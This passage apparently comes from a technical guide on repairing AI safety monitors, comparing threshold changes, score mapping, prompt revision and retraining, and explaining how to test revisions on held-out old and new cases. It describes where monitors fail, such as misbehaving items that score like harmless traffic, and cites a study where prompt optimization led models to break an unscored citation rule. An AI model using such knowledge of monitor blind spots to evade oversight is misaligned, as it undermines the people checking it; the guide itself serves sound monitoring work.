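A new prompt can also change the verdict on any item. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to a prompt for answering questions from supplied documents. With one small model, the number of answers that passed the checks fell from 26 to 9 out of 30.

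In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used GEPA and two other automatic methods to improve prompts for a question-answering task, scoring only whether the answer was right. Exact matches rose by 21 to 34 points, but responses that broke a citation rule also rose by a net 11 to 42 points. Almost all the new violations occurred because the optimized prompts led the model to reason first and reach its 200-token limit before answering. With 1,024 tokens, the problem disappeared. A revised judge prompt could cause the same failure if the judge's token limit is not raised.

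Retraining can teach a monitor distinctions that adjusting a threshold or calibration map can't, but it usually needs more labels and can affect how the monitor handles any earlier case. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that training on new data can severely damage earlier skills, although brief training on a few old examples can undo some of the damage.

| Repair | Labels used in these studies | What it can't fix | Old cases at risk |
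|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1,000 stored harmless prompts (Shire and Kim) | Bad items that score below harmless ones | Items with scores near the cut-off |
| Score mapping | 16 to 200 | A wrong order | Items whose new score crosses the cut-off |
| Prompt | 20 to 152 new ones per timed revision (Kleinkop and colleagues) | Distinctions the judge's model can't make | Any item |
| Retraining | 480 in one trial (Sandoval and Topcu) | Unclear or inconsistent labels | Any item |

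These counts come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. It makes sense to start with the smallest repair that could fix the known errors. If the missed items score just below the threshold, lowering it may be enough. If they score like ordinary harmless traffic, a threshold low enough to catch them would send reviewers too many false flags, so the monitor needs a new prompt or retraining.

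### Testing the repair on old and new cases

A repair tested only on new cases can look successful while making the monitor worse overall. Suppose a developer holds back 200 old cases and 100 new ones from the repair, then tests both versions on them:

| | Old cases correct | New cases correct | Accuracy if 20% of traffic is new | Accuracy if 50% is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current monitor | 180 of 200 | 75 of 100 | 87% | 82.5% |
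| Revised monitor | 170 of 200 | 90 of 100 | 86% | 87.5% |

On the new cases alone, the gain is 15 points. If all errors are equally bad, the revision is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the traffic is new. Testing only on old cases has the opposite fault, since it would lead to rejecting this revision even if the new kind of traffic had replaced the old. This fault may have affected the revision at turn 265 in the shop experiment.

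Neither group should include the cases used to make the repair, because a revised prompt can do well on those cases without improving on others. Both groups also need many examples of misbehaviour. Otherwise, a revision that stops catching an old kind of misbehaviour could pass because it raises fewer false flags.

As with judge upgrades, the developer should also count how many individual results changed. In *VeRO* (2026), a study of automatically improved AI agents, one revised agent passed 27 of 89 tasks, as many as before, but it had gained six tasks and lost six others.

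Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. If a revision breaks 3% of old cases, a random sample of 100 will include at least one broken case about 95% of the time.

Allowing no losses is too strict. Han and Kim tried rejecting any prompt with a net loss on any requirement, which ruled out all 21 optimized prompts on one task. In three runs, even the original prompt failed when they tested it against itself, because one or two answers had changed by chance. A developer can measure this noise with a repeat run, as for judge upgrades, and set the allowance for losses slightly above it. The allowance may need to be smaller for serious kinds of misbehaviour than for minor ones.

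After these tests, the current monitor and the revision can both score the same live traffic while only the current one acts on it. For monitors that only flag or pass, any difference in accuracy comes from the items they disagree on. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 10,000 items, and human reviewers find the revision right on 130 and the current monitor right on 70. The revision is then 0.6 percentage points more accurate on that traffic, and the comparison took 200 labels. Items that both versions miss won't be among those 200, so the regular random sample has to continue.
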